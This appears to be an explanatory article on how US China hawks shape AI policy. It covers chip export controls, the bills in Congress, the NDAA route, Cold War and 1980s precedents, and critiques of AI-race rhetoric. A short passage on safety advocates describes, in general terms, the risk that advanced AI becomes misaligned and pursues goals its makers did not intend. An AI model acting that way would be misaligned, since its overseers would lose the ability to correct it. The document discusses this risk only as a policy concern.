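# National-security hawks and the race with China in American AI politics

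## Who the China hawks are and what they want from AI

China hawks in American AI politics are members of Congress, officials and analysts from both parties who see China as the main rival of the United States and care more about denying it an advantage than about trading with it. They judge an AI policy mainly by whether it keeps the United States in front. Most of them describe AI as a race between the two countries that one side will win. This race frame is the source of their urgency, though many of their opponents use it too. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said at a hearing in June 2026 that "the nation that leads in AI will set the terms of the world's economy" and will hold the high ground in military power. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described support from both parties at that hearing for keeping the American lead.

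Congress has passed little AI legislation, and China bills are among the few AI bills that draw lopsided votes. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42-2 for a bill to require licences for exports of certain AI chips, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In March it voted 42-0 for a bill to track where such chips end up, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

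### Chips, weights and talent

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text, code and images and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs improve. This requires processing power, known as compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes tens of thousands of those chips running for weeks or months.

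Chips get most of the hawks' attention because a government can stop them at a border and because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. Export controls, which forbid the sale of a technology to foreign buyers or require a license for it, can therefore focus on a handful of companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. In February 2026 the chairmen of two House committees asked the administration to press allies for countrywide controls on every chipmaking tool and component "that China cannot produce indigenously", as Business Standard's *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools*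 (2026) reported. They also wanted to stop foreign engineers from servicing the machines that Chinese factories already own, which need maintenance to keep working.

Border checks cannot stop a Chinese company from renting time on American chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department issued a rule against such remote access in November 2026.

Unlike chips, a model's weights are a file, and whoever copies the file has the model without having paid for the compute to train it. One theft from an American laboratory could undo much of what the chip controls achieve. Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), and export licensing cannot recover those copies.

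Talent is the hardest of the three to control. Few people know how to train a frontier model well, and many of the best in American labs were born abroad. Hawks disagree about whether to recruit more foreign researchers or screen them more strictly.

How much the race with China matters depends on how capable one expects AI to become. Hawks who see AI as a very useful military tool want a lead like the one the United States has had in fighter aircraft. Others expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all intellectual work, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In their view, even a short lead could be decisive, which makes the case for denying China chips much stronger.

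### The members and their bills

"Faction" here refers to a pattern in how the China hawks vote and which bills they sponsor. They have no organisation, membership list or agreed programme, but they sit on the same few committees: armed services, which write the annual defense bill; intelligence; House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, which handle export-control law in their respective chambers; and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

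The House created the Select Committee on 10 January 2023 by 365 votes to 65. More than 140 Democrats joined all the Republicans, according to Roll Call's *House finds bipartisan agreement on a China focused committee* (2023). Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, became its first chairman. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), which established the committee, limits it to 16 members and gives it "no authority to take legislative action on any bill". It may investigate, hold hearings and make recommendations. Its influence comes from its members, who sponsor those recommendations as bills and take them to committees that can legislate.

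John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, now chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP. When the rule on remote access came out, he said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's top Democrat until early 2026, wanted much the same thing but put more weight on repression. He told Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party sought high-end chips for its military, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. The two men jointly urged the outgoing Biden administration to go through with a worldwide framework for limiting chip exports. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who chaired Foreign Affairs when the Select Committee began, used stronger language than either, calling the party "an existential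 threat to our nation" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds Creation of House Select Committee on China* (2023).

In the Senate, China hawks have worked with Democrats on export controls. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who agrees with him on little else, both back the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say over advanced chip exports. Banks has pressed for American buyers to get chips before foreign ones. Warren objects to chief executives and presidents settling export policy between themselves, and wants Congress to write it. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, leads the MATCH Act, which would push allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. One of his co-sponsors is Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, who says President Trump "is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Tom Cotton, an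 Arkansas Republican, wants location tracking on advanced chips. The House version of his bill, the Chip Security Act, has a Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, and a Democratic one, Bill Foster (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026).

Less visible bills follow the same pattern. In August 2026 Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced four together. According to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, the bills would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities, extend the time to prosecute export violations from five years to ten, give BIS up to 25 outside specialists, and order a review of whether American affiliates of blacklisted foreign companies can buy what their parent companies cannot. All four had House companion bills with sponsors from both parties.

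Lawmakers cast the same vote for different reasons. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, is concerned about weapons and wants Congress to review chip sales much as it reviews arms sales. He said Nvidia could sell the chips to anyone if they were for playing Halo. Krishnamoorthi talks about human rights, Banks about American customers and Warren about corporate power. These different motives make the coalition broad, but it is probably less solid than a 42-0 vote makes it look.

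The hawks are a loose group, and a seat on the Select Committee evidently does not make someone a hawk on chips. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, succeeded Krishnamoorthi on the committee and promptly took a softer line. He would not send China Nvidia's current or coming generations of chips, but he is "fine" with selling older ones once the United States has a lead of two or three years, according to Newsmax's *Leading House Dem Backs Nvidia H200 Sales to China* (2026). Opponents of controls also come from both parties. In January 2025 Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the top Republican and the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned the Biden administration against "draconian restrictions" on chip exports.

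Party interest matters too. Senate Democrats pressed for votes on the chip bills during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, partly to embarrass Trump. Republicans had an incentive to avoid embarrassing him. Most of them kept quiet when the administration cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, according to an opinion article in The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Publicly fighting a president of their own party is much riskier politically for members than casting a committee vote.

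### Where the ideas come from

Much of the hawks' program predates ChatGPT. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice-chairman. Its final report, in March 2021, warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. The commissioners wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, coordinate controls on lithography machines with the Netherlands and Japan, spend far more on research, and admit more skilled immigrants. Hawks in Congress took up the recommendations on chipmaking and lithography with much more enthusiasm than the one on immigration.

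An older body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, dates from 2000. Congressional leaders of both parties appoint its twelve members, who make recommendations to Congress every year. In 2024 they recommended a crash programme to build AGI.

Think tanks supply policy detail and many of the witnesses, and they do not all agree. Michael Sobolik of the conservative Hudson Institute backed the Biden framework even though "industry may not like it". Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security pointed out that it could put American firms at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the MATCH Act critical to American and allied dominance in chipmaking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Georgetown University's Center for Security and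 Emerging Technology also regularly publishes research on chips and talent.

### Accelerationists, chip sellers and populists

Many people in Washington talk about beating China, but not all of them are hawks. Their positions on chip sales are a good way to tell them apart.

Accelerationists in the technology industry want companies to build and sell AI as fast as possible. They cite the race with China to oppose regulation, arguing that whatever slows an American company helps a Chinese one. On chips, this argument puts them at odds with the hawks. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders to keep Cotton's tracking bill out of the defense act. It argued that the bill would reinforce a perception abroad that American products "cannot be trusted". Roll Call named Anthropic, the developer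 of the Claude models, as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying against the chip bills.

Some officials favour selling chips to China and present this as the tougher policy. Their best argument is that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei, China's leading chip designer, a protected home market where it can grow and improve. Trump allowed H200 sales on condition that the government receive 25% of the proceeds. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed Mast's licensing bill in January 2026 and endorsed a post that said it "handicaps" the president's ability to position the country against China. Mast replied that Sacks was free to advise selling H200s, but that his own advice was the opposite. Both men claimed to be defending the American lead, so their dispute depends on the empirical question of whether withholding chips slows China's AI developers more than a protected market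 speeds up Huawei.

Populists hostile to Big Tech start from distrust of the companies. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill in January 2025 to cut off trade in AI technology with China in both directions, which makes his position on chips at least as strict as the hawks'. But he also wants to regulate American AI companies, which many hawks do not support because they fear it would slow the companies down. Warren belongs to both camps. She objects to Nvidia's sales because of China and also because of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who she said "should be nowhere near the negotiating table" when Xi came to Washington.

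### What safety advocates want

Safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or through loss of control. An example of misuse is someone using a model to help make a pathogen or attack a power grid. The concern about loss of control is that AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Training rewards a model for its outputs, and developers cannot yet reliably tell from the weights what goals it has learned. They can fix a wrong goal in a weak system, but might not be able to do so in one that already outperforms people at most things. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

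Most safety advocates want developers to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, guard the weights against theft, and hold back any model that fails its tests. Some want to slow or pause frontier development, and many of them would seek an agreement with China to keep the slowdown or pause in place.

China hawks and AI safety advocates can want the same law on chips and model weights for different reasons. Location tracking helps hawks catch chip smugglers, while safety advocates may like it because a government that knows where the chips are could one day verify a limit on training. Stolen weights are bad on either view, since a thief gets the model and has no reason to keep its safeguards. The two groups disagree about speed. A hawk who believes the US is in a race with China thinks a pause would give away the lead and expects Beijing to break any agreement. The underlying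 disagreement is about whether it would be worse for China to get the most powerful AI first or for anyone to get it before they can control it, though people debating export licences rarely have to choose.

### How a China bill becomes law

Most of these bills would struggle to become law on their own, because floor time is scarce and a president can veto them, so their sponsors try to attach them to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). By 2025, Congress had enacted an NDAA for 64 consecutive fiscal years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The act sets policy and authorises programmes, but separate appropriations bills provide the money. According to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release has come through the NDAA.

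The armed services committees of the House and Senate each draft a version. The act for fiscal year 2026 then went through the stages that the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* sets out:

1. The House passed its version on 10 September 2025, by 231 votes to 196.
2. The Senate passed its own on 9 October, 77-20.
3. Negotiators from the two committees agreed a single text, which the House approved on 10 December, 312-112, and the Senate on 17 December, 77-20.
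4. Trump signed it on 18 December.

A sponsor can add a China bill to the defense bill during drafting, as a floor amendment, or in the manager's amendment, a large bundle of amendments that the committee chairman accepts and offers as one. The private negotiation over the final text matters most. There, committee chairmen can object to provisions in their areas of authority, and the White House can lobby for changes. The three main chip bills of 2026 needed the consent of several leaders. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, was the last to give it, on 3 December. Once a provision is in the final text, a president has to accept it or veto the whole bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)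 that he expected Trump to accept almost anything in the bill because Trump wants the defense spending.

The same negotiation also lets opponents kill a bill with little public attention. Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for chips, dropped out of the 2026 act at this stage after Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support. Limits on American investment in Chinese technology survived the same talks, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) had predicted, and became law.

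## Sputnik, the missile gap and the Japanese chip scare

Since the 1950s American politicians have warned several times that a foreign rival was overtaking the United States in a decisive technology, and people on both sides of the argument about China and AI cite those episodes. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. Those sceptical of describing AI development as a race prefer to cite the missile gap, which never existed. The Japanese chip scare of the 1980s is probably closer to the present dispute than either, because it concerned semiconductors and included a contest between governments to build AI.

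### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The satellite did little more than send a radio signal, but defense officials worried about the rocket, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. Moscow had announced a successful test of such a weapon, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), that August. Many Americans also concluded that Soviet schools and laboratories had overtaken theirs.

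The alarm took some weeks to build. On the first evening, according to NASA, some Americans went outside to look for the satellite and others stayed in to watch a new comedy. President Dwight Eisenhower had never thought of his satellite programme as a race, and he waited until 9 October to comment publicly. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he was also calm for a private reason, which was that his administration wanted to fly spy satellites over the Soviet Union and expected Moscow to object. Donald Quarles, a senior Pentagon official, remarked that the Soviets had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by sending a satellite over other countries first.

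The Soviet Union clearly led in large rockets, but there was much less evidence that it led in nuclear strength, and photographs from the U-2 spy plane suggested that it did not. Congress and the press still wanted action, and within a year of Sputnik's launch the federal government had set up three lasting programmes. In February 1958 Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to fund speculative military research. In July he signed the law that established NASA as a civilian space agency. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

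Supporters of an existing education bill used the scare to promote it. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure suggested presenting the bill as a defense measure to improve its chances. Its sponsors put "National Defense" in the title, and Congress appealed to "the present emergency" in the text of the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*. The House approved the final version by 212 votes to 85 and the Senate by 66 to 15. Sponsors of AI bills now use the annual defense bill for much the same purpose.

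Eisenhower's judgment held up better than his critics'. The Soviet Union stayed ahead in heavy rockets for several years and put the first man into orbit in 1961. But the first American ICBM became operational in September 1959, four months before the first Soviet one went on combat duty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By then Eisenhower had agreed to a bigger defense budget than he thought the country needed.

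### The missile gap

After Sputnik, a general worry about Soviet rockets became a specific fear of surprise attack. The United States relied mainly on bombers at unprotected bases. If the Soviet Union had several hundred ICBMs by 1961 and the United States had a few dozen, a Soviet first strike might destroy too many bombers on the ground for the Americans to retaliate in strength.

In the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Fred Kaplan, a journalist who has written a history of nuclear strategy, traced the fear of a missile gap to an earlier mistake about bombers. In 1956 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have 500 long-range bombers by 1961. They had relied partly on a count at a 1955 air show, where the Soviets flew the same planes past the foreign attachés repeatedly. CIA economists then worked out that Soviet factories could not be building nearly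 that many. The analysts who believed in a Soviet build-up decided that Moscow must have switched to missiles, and they kept their forecast at 500.

Evidence of Soviet missiles was thin. In August 1960 the intelligence agencies admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They still gave three projections for mid-1963: 200 launchers from Army and Navy intelligence, 400 from the director of the CIA and 700 from the Air Force. The agencies based these numbers largely on what Soviet strategy seemed to require and what Soviet factories could probably produce.

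John F. Kennedy, the Democratic presidential candidate, made the gap a campaign issue. *Where the Missile Gap Went* counts at least nine speeches in which he warned of it. In his address to veterans that October, *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention, Miami Beach, FL*, Kennedy (1960) quoted General Maxwell Taylor's warning about "a missile gap" and said the Soviets would soon be outproducing the United States by two or three to one. He attributed the ratio to the administration's own testimony, which was partly justified, since Eisenhower's defense secretary had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles.

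It is less clear than people often assume that Kennedy knew there was no missile gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* uses a letter to Eisenhower from Allen Dulles, the CIA director, to show that Dulles briefed Kennedy on Soviet missiles on 23 July 1960. But the CIA's own estimate was far too high, and just over a week later Dulles endorsed the projection of 400 launchers. In 1960 nobody in Washington could prove that the missiles were not there. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* therefore gives American intelligence too much credit when it says that spies and U-2 photographs had already disproved the gap and that Richard Nixon, Kennedy's opponent, kept quiet to protect the secret.

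In February 1961, weeks after Kennedy took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters privately that there was no missile gap. The White House called the resulting stories "absolutely wrong", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Kennedy then won two supplemental appropriations that together raised the defense budget by more than 15%. Preble argues in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) that the administration kept the myth going to justify the build-up.

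Satellite photographs and a Soviet spy provided the evidence that ended the argument. CORONA, the first American spy satellite, returned usable photographs in August 1960 and better ones the following summer. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, told them in 1961 that the great Soviet missile force was a hoax. In June 1961 the American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. In September they cut this to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

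Even the September figure was too high. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history, set the forecasts of February 1960 beside the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

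The largest error was about Soviet plans. Analysts had watched repeated tests of the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, and assumed that Moscow would deploy it widely. It was a good rocket but a poor weapon, because crews could not leave its supercooled fuel in the tanks for long and each launcher needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment. Soviet leaders decided to field very few and wait for a smaller missile, but the Americans did not know this.

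They also had trouble interpreting an absence of evidence. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles could require as many as 500,000 construction workers, who should have been visible somewhere. But U-2 flights had not covered the whole country, and they stopped after the Soviets shot down one of the planes in May 1960. Air Force officers concluded that the missiles were in the areas that had not been photographed. The Army's intelligence chief correctly objected that dismissing negative evidence "leads to unrealistic over-estimation".

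Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged Americans to overestimate his missile force. In February 1959 he announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper presented the claim as fact in June. Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. The U.S. Air Force stood to gain more bombers and missiles from a high estimate, though Greg Thielmann, who wrote the Arms Control Association's account, cautions that this does not establish its motives. CIA analysts had no such interest but still overestimated the Soviet force, partly because a tiny one would have contradicted what nearly everyone believed about Soviet aims.

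### Japanese chips and the response to them

Market figures made Japan's advance in the 1980s much easier to establish. American companies had invented the memory chips that computers use to hold data while they work, but Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba took most of that business. Intel stopped making those chips in 1985, and the next year Japanese companies passed American ones in worldwide chip sales. Pentagon advisers warned in 1987 that the armed forces would come to depend on foreign suppliers for the electronics in their weapons.

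The two countries disagreed about the cause. American chipmakers accused the Japanese of keeping foreigners out of their market and of dumping, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. Japanese companies replied that their chips were better. There was truth in that too, as American buyers had found that Japanese memory chips failed less often.

Ronald Reagan's administration negotiated the Semiconductor Agreement with Japan in 1986. Japan agreed to stop dumping chips and to help foreign companies sell more of theirs in Japan, where they had roughly a tenth of the market. A side letter, secret at first, mentioned an expectation that the foreign share would exceed 20% within five years. American officials treated this as a promise, but Japanese officials did not. In April 1987 Reagan put 100% tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods, including computers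 and televisions, saying Japan had broken the agreement.

That year 14 American companies also formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA and the members matched it. By the time SEMATECH gave up federal money in 1996, it had received more than $800 million.

A scandal made the mood worse. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company, had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Both sales broke the rules of CoCom, the committee through which the Western allies and Japan coordinated export controls. After the story came out in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and Congress later banned imports from Toshiba Machine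 for three years. How much the machines helped is still disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. The case showed how much export controls depend on companies in allied countries, a problem the hawks' MATCH Act tries to address.

American chipmakers recovered. Foreign companies reached a 20% share of the Japanese market in late 1992, and the United States regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993. Washington probably does not deserve most of the credit. Intel had moved into microprocessors, where it had little Japanese competition, and South Korean companies undercut the Japanese in memory. The price floors that followed the 1986 agreement had raised costs for American computer makers and profits for Japanese chipmakers.

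SEMATECH's supporters say it rescued American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found that members cut their own research spending after joining, which suggests that public money partly replaced private money, though it may also mean that members stopped duplicating each other's work. The rescue failed in lithography, where SEMATECH spent heavily on the American machine maker GCA, which still closed in 1993. The Dutch company ASML now dominates that market. Congress subsidised chipmakers again with the CHIPS Act of 2022.

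### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. Engineers distinguished the four earlier generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors. The ministry wanted the fifth generation to reason, and hoped it would translate languages, understand speech and give expert advice.

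The design used logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps a computer should take. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, such as "Aiko is Ken's mother" and "a mother's mother is a grandmother", and the computer searches for a chain of rules that answers a question. Finding a long chain takes a lot of searching, so the Japanese planned to use many processors in parallel, each following a different chain. They thought that with enough processors and rules, a machine could reason about medicine or law at a useful speed.

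Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan might take over the computer industry this way. Japan's success in memory chips made the warning believable. But no fifth-generation computer existed, and the evidence for the AI threat itself consisted mainly of a plan and a budget.

Governments responded anyway. Britain started the Alvey Programme, the European Community set up its own research programme, and American companies formed a joint laboratory in Texas. DARPA, the agency created in response to Sputnik, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The initiative funded chip manufacture, computer architecture and AI software, in the hope that advances at each level would support the next. To give researchers concrete targets, DARPA chose three military applications: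 a vehicle that could drive itself off-road, a computer assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

Neither programme produced the machines its planners had described. The Japanese built working parallel computers and a good deal of software, but the project failed commercially. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that special machines for logic had little advantage by the time they were ready. A more basic problem was that people had to write the programs' rules by hand. They could not write enough rules to cover everyday situations, and the programs failed badly in cases nobody had foreseen.

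DARPA's researchers ran into the same difficulty. Their vehicle could follow a road slowly under good conditions, but it was far from ready for a battlefield. New managers at DARPA doubted that the AI work would produce useful results and cut much of its funding in the late 1980s. Some of the research did prove useful, particularly in parallel computing and speech recognition, and military planners used a scheduling program from the initiative during the Gulf War.

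Japan and the United States had spent ten years competing over a method that could not have delivered what either wanted. The AI systems that hawks now worry about came mostly from another approach, in which a neural network learns from examples instead of following rules that people write. DARPA paid for some early work of this kind, including a small network that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained to steer a van in 1989. But neural networks were not central to either government's plan, and for another two decades computers were too slow and data too scarce for them to do much.

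### Threat inflation and race rhetoric

Critics of the race frame think Washington is repeating the mistake. Thielmann calls the missile gap a recurring phenomenon and cites the 1998 Rumsfeld Commission, which concluded that several emerging missile states could deploy ICBMs within five years. He says officials tend to assume a rival will do what it could do, the experts who judge a threat often work for organisations that would profit from it, and the rival usually wants to look strong. The second point fits AI well, because executives who warn Congress about China also want government contracts and lighter regulation.

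In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) offered an early analysis of the dangers of talking about AI development as a race. They considered this rhetoric separately from an actual race, and warned that the risks included cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They also thought the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

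Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh has since taken a harder line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) similarly places the real race to AGI among mostly American companies. He also worked on the research for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians of both parties have given up domestic regulation as a result. It quotes Senators Cruz and Cantwell each calling for the United States to beat China.

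This work is persuasive about who spreads the race frame and who benefits from it, but the frame could still be accurate. The Air Force benefited from fear of Soviet rockets, but the Soviet Union really had launched Sputnik. The critics also mostly attack one version of the frame, the race to AGI or superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that such a race is under way, though it accepts that some of the people involved believe it is. A hawk who worries about Chinese drones or cyberattacks can agree that there is no such race and still want chip controls.

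The critics' better argument may be that a false belief in a race can start one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China might feel compelled to compete if the American story of a race takes hold. The Soviet case offers some support. The historian Tim Naftali said at the JFK Library's forum that Soviet records show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and bluffed to hide their weakness. The Americans believed the bluff and built more missiles. McNamara later told Kennedy, on a secret White House recording, that the myth of a missile gap had done "great harm to the nation".

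### What the scares paid for

Defenders of a strong response to China can argue that some of these scares led to worthwhile spending. ARPA funded the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. College enrolment rose from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and according to a Senate history reproduced on time.graphics, many students could attend only because of loans under the 1958 education act. The act probably helped, but enrolment would have risen a good deal without it, because the large generation born after the Second World War reached college age in those years.

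On defense, Kennedy said that if the country had to err, he wanted it "to err on the side of security". But how much an error matters depends on what the government buys. Student loans and laboratories are useful even if the rival turns out to be behind. Extra missiles are then worth much less, and they may frighten the other side into building its own. Many of the measures China hawks want today would limit China's access to chips, chipmaking machines and model weights. The benefits of the education and research spending that followed Sputnik are a good argument for the hawks' proposals on research and skilled immigration, but a weak one for export controls, which need separate evidence.

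### How the China case differs

Chinese AI is far easier to assess than Soviet missiles were in 1960, when nobody outside the Soviet Union could count them. Several leading Chinese companies release open-weight models, so American researchers can test a new one on the same problems as an American model within days of its release. These tests generally place the best Chinese models close behind the best American ones. Benchmark scores can mislead, since developers sometimes train for the test, but an error as large as the missile gap is very unlikely for models that anyone can run. China also has AI products in use, which Japan's Fifth Generation project never achieved.

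Testing cannot reveal models that a company or an army keeps secret, and it reveals little about what the Chinese government intends. This limit matters because the missile forecasters judged the engineering fairly well but misjudged what Soviet leaders had decided to do with the missile. In 1959, a CIA panel got the SS-6's weight about right and estimated its warhead correctly. A strong Chinese model is evidence that Chinese companies could compete for AGI, but to judge whether Beijing has decided to race for it, American analysts have to rely on speeches, budgets and purchases of compute.

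The Japanese precedent does not fit China because the political relationships differ. Japan was an ally that relied on American troops for its defense and on American customers for much of its trade, so Washington could press it to accept limits on its prices and a target for foreign chip sales in Japan. China is both a commercial competitor and a military rival, and the United States has no comparable leverage over it.

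## The CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for the American semiconductor industry, along with a 25% tax credit for building chip factories. Washington had spent far less on SEMATECH, an earlier chip research consortium. Export-control bills cost taxpayers very little, so the act is a better test of how much lawmakers will pay to stay ahead of China. It passed with votes from both parties, but most Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

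### How a research bill became a chip bill

The act grew out of two bills. In May 2020 Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act in the Senate. It would have put about $100 billion over five years into research on AI, quantum computing, semiconductors and other fields. Mike Gallagher and Ro Khanna, who later held senior posts on the House Select Committee, sponsored it in the House. A month later Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner introduced the CHIPS for America Act to pay companies to build chip factories, or fabs, in the United States. TSMC had just announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona after talks with the State Department.

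Congress moved faster on chip factories than on research. In July 2020 the Senate voted 96-4 to add Cornyn and Warner's plan to the annual defense bill. The resulting law allowed the Commerce Department to give grants to chipmakers but provided no money for the grants.

Schumer, by then majority leader, combined the research programme and $52 billion for chips with many trade and foreign-policy measures in the US Innovation and Competition Act. The Senate passed it 68 to 32 in June 2021. In February 2022 the House passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, with almost no Republican support.

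Negotiators spent months trying to combine the two bills. They disagreed most over trade and foreign relations, according to AIP (2022), the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. Many disputes about research did not follow party lines, but those about protecting it from foreign governments were more partisan. Then Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, said his party would not support any compromise while Democrats were preparing a separate bill on climate, health and taxes. Democrats planned to pass it through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs no Republican votes in an evenly divided Senate.

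In mid-July Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat whose vote his party needed, appeared to reject most of the budget bill. McConnell's threat lapsed, and Schumer put forward a smaller package that kept the chip money, the tax credit and the science programmes but dropped most of the trade provisions. The law firm White & Case (2022) described its contents as the most popular parts of the two earlier bills.

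The chip money saved the research programme that Schumer and Young had started with. But while Congress appropriated the $52.7 billion for chips, it only authorised most of the research funding, and later spending deals fell tens of billions of dollars short of the authorised amount.

### Grants, the tax credit and the limits on China

Of the $52.7 billion, $39 billion was for semiconductor manufacturing and $11 billion for semiconductor research. The Commerce Department chooses which companies receive grants and pays them as they reach agreed milestones. Any company that builds a qualifying factory can claim the tax credit, and if the credit exceeds the company's tax bill, the Treasury pays the difference in cash.

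Congress attached conditions, known as guardrails, to stop companies from taking American subsidies while expanding in China. For ten years, a company that accepts a grant may not significantly expand chip production in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Commerce Department's 2023 rules limit the expansion of an advanced factory to 5% of its capacity. The rules are more lenient on older chips, which for processors means the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. Companies may expand an existing plant for such chips by up to 10%, and may build a new one if at least 85% of its output goes into products for the local market. Recipients must also avoid certain joint research and technology licensing with Chinese entities that the US government considers a security concern. The department can reclaim the whole grant from a company that breaks the agreement.

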